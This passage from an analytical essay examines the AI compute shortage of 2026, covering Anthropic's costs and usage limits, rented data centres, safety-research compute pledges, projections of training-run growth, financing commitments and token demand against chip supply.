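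In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic avoided part of this choice by spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Its total compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, by Forlini's figure, to nearly $10 billion, so short-term compute accounts for the entire increase.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed these machines for most of its $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million profit the quarter before. A price only 13% above that of long-term compute would be enough to account for a loss this large. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70.

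Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres that partners build and run for it. Until that capacity is available, it must pay more for both research and serving to keep them at the levels it wants.

### Usage limits, delays and a smaller model

Anthropic had already tightened Claude's usage limits in late March for weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to the newsletter LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers who ran into limits and outages. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) adds that frequent outages drove some business customers to competitors.

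A laboratory loses less by limiting use at peak hours than by limiting it all day. It needs enough machines for the busiest hour, so a customer who moves a long job from a busy morning to the evening frees a machine when demand is high and uses one that might otherwise have been idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Anthropic also gave customers incentives to use Claude at quieter times.

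The shortage began with a forecast that was too low. The website AI Productivity, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had planned for growth of about 10 times, but that growth was eight times higher than planned. If both figures are annual rates, as Anthropic's revenue indicates, demand would have tripled in a quarter instead of growing 1.8 times, which would have put it at about 1.7 times the plan. A laboratory that books machines a year or more ahead can't make up even this difference quickly.

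A competitor with spare machines can attract the customers that a laboratory turns away. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* attributes the more generous limits on OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, to OpenAI's larger supply of compute.

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, the opposite choice from a laboratory that limits customers to protect its research. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, close to half of what Epoch AI estimates xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so it didn't give up on training, but it apparently valued the rent more than the extra training or serving it could have done.

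Shortages have also delayed products. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman wrote that the company had run out of GPUs, and subscribers to its cheaper Plus plan had to wait until more arrived. GitHub paused new sign-ups for its programming assistant, Copilot, in April 2026, according to LongYield.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a less clear case. Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because more reinforcement learning on a smaller model promised better returns than another very large pre-training run. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year, so it probably chose the smaller run because it was the better use of the compute, not because serving users left too little for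 a larger one.

### Safety research

Little is known about how much compute laboratories give to safety research. Anthropic's published totals combine safety research with training and other research, as do Denain and Wu's estimates. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty does not require a minimum amount of compute for safety research.

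OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, to use over four years. The team would study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI dissolved it less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

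Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would soon have become a small share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 amount is about 1.2% of the 2025 amount. The pledge may have included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger. If OpenAI had instead promised a fixed share of each year's compute, the amount would have grown with the company.

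Any such share also depends on what a company counts as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and testing it before release both take compute, but they are also part of making a product. A laboratory could report a large share by including this work, or a small one by counting only research with no commercial use.

Safety research has a weak claim to compute when machines are scarce, because its benefits are hard to express as revenue and mostly go to people outside the company. A delay of a few days also harms it less than it harms a training run. Its claim is stronger if a laboratory can't release a model until the safety tests are finished, because delaying the tests then delays revenue.

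### How long final training runs can outgrow total compute

If final training runs grow faster than a laboratory's total compute, they take a larger share each year. With growth factors g for final runs and c for total compute, the time until the share rises from s to S is

years = ln(S ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ c)

The table starts from a share of 10%, close to the share of research spending in the estimate for OpenAI.

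| Yearly growth of final runs | Yearly growth of total compute | Years until final runs take half | Years until they take everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 times | 4 times | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| 4 times | 4 times | Never | Never |

The laboratory would have to change course well before the time shown in the last column, because it also needs compute for customers and experiments. Suppose serving customers stays at 27% of total compute and the laboratory wants to spend at least two dollars on experiments for each dollar on final training runs. Final runs can then take at most 24% of the total. If they grow fivefold a year while the total grows threefold, they reach that share in 1.7 years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total unless the laboratory cuts the share for serving or experiments.

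Current growth is closer to the lower rows of the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while compute for frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold, though data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. Anthropic's spending has risen just as quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. At such rates, a laboratory can expand final runs, experiments and serving together for many years with little change in each one's share of compute.

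But the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. OpenAI can keep growing fourfold only by using a larger part of that stock, so the same calculation applies again at a higher level:

compute for a final run = world's compute × laboratory's share × final run's share of the laboratory

Neither share can exceed 100%, so raising one is a one-off gain, even if a laboratory spreads it over several years. Once the shares stop rising, the training run can grow no faster than the world's compute.

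OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Using all the world's AI compute would multiply OpenAI's supply by about eight, and putting that whole supply into one final training run would multiply the run's compute by another ten, for a combined factor of 80. If the compute used in final runs grows fivefold a year and the world's compute grows threefold, final runs would use up that factor in 8.6 years, when a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world. If the laboratory can use at most 40% of the world's compute and the run at most 30% of the laboratory's, which is more plausible, the factor is about ten and lasts 4.4 years.

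Epoch AI gives a similar example for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they have 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, they double their share in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

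If compute grew more slowly, progress would continue and a laboratory would not have to shrink either training or serving. Even with flat spending, the industry would add new and better chips each year. A laboratory whose compute only doubles every year can still double both uses. It faces a hard choice when one use needs to grow faster than its total compute and it can no longer raise that use's share.

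### Whether money can keep up

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. If its compute spending started at $40 billion a year and continued to grow fourfold a year, it would spend $895 billion in two and a half years. The commitments extend through 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic would therefore have to sign many more contracts to keep growing at its recent pace for long.

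About $70 billion of the commitments, however, falls due within the next 12 months, according to Hindustan Times. If compute spending started at $40 billion a year and tripled over those 12 months, it would total about $73 billion, so Anthropic has already contracted for almost threefold growth.

Revenue also has to rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is available. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The cost estimate spreads most payments evenly over each contract, but actual payments will start lower and increase as machines arrive.

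Lenders are limiting their risk by releasing money gradually. Epoch AI describes $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's leased TPUs. Investors will pay this out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays close to the value of the equipment the lenders could claim if Anthropic stopped paying. This makes large purchases easier to finance, but makes the growth of compute depend on Anthropic's ability to keep paying rent.

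### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

Customer demand could force a choice sooner than training does. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold every year.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user. It calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on reading memory, then corrected the results using 111 measured runs. The estimate varied fortyfold depending on the length of the requests.

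The demand estimate starts with the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some of Apple's software engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all the software engineers in the world who use AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The last two columns below combine these figures with the two growth rates.

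| Input tokens per request | Supply (output tokens per second) | Years until demand exceeds supply, high estimate | Years until demand exceeds supply, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | Already exceeded | 0.8 |

The shortage is therefore likely to come first for agents that work with long contexts, and could be years away for short conversations. According to Epoch AI's separate index, agent capacity has lately grown faster than the 3.4 times in this estimate, but much more slowly than the number of tokens.

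The supply figures cover only about 40% of the world's AI compute, which makes them too low. But they also assume that all of the chips counted serve customers, with none used for training or research, which makes them too high. If all the world's AI chips were equally suitable and their owners used 27% of them for serving, the upper limit for Anthropic's share, supply would be about two thirds of the amounts in the table. The dates would then come about four to five months sooner.

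The weakest part of the argument for a shortage is its use of token counts. A small model uses much less compute per token than a large one, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth in tokens comes from small models. If compute per token fell by a factor of 2.9 a year, a tenfold yearly rise in tokens would require only 3.4 times as much compute each year, and supply could keep up indefinitely.

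Efficiency at a fixed level of performance has improved faster than that. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the cost of reaching a given level falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Customers satisfied with last year's performance could use several times as many tokens on the same chips. But many switch to the newest model or give it longer tasks, and cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. The compute saved depends on how much of the efficiency gain customers use to get better answers instead.

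Prices give mixed evidence of a compute shortage. Hourly GPU rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits a shortage. Yet Anthropic says it reduced the cost per task by about 40% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and kept its margins. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, perhaps because of competition. If tokens get cheaper while GPU rents rise, either efficiency gains must have offset the higher rents or sellers must have accepted smaller margins.

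Epoch AI expects that a real compute shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models. Companies would keep using those models for valuable work such as programming, while most people would move to smaller ones. The AI these people use would not necessarily get worse, because the next year's small models might match the large ones they could no longer afford. Higher prices would also affect how laboratories divide their compute, because each machine that serves users would earn more profit, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for research.

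Demand might also grow more slowly than either trend implies. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming agent Claude Code, is close to saturation. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, but the company had too few machines in the third quarter to serve everyone who wanted to buy, so the slowdown isn't good evidence of saturation.
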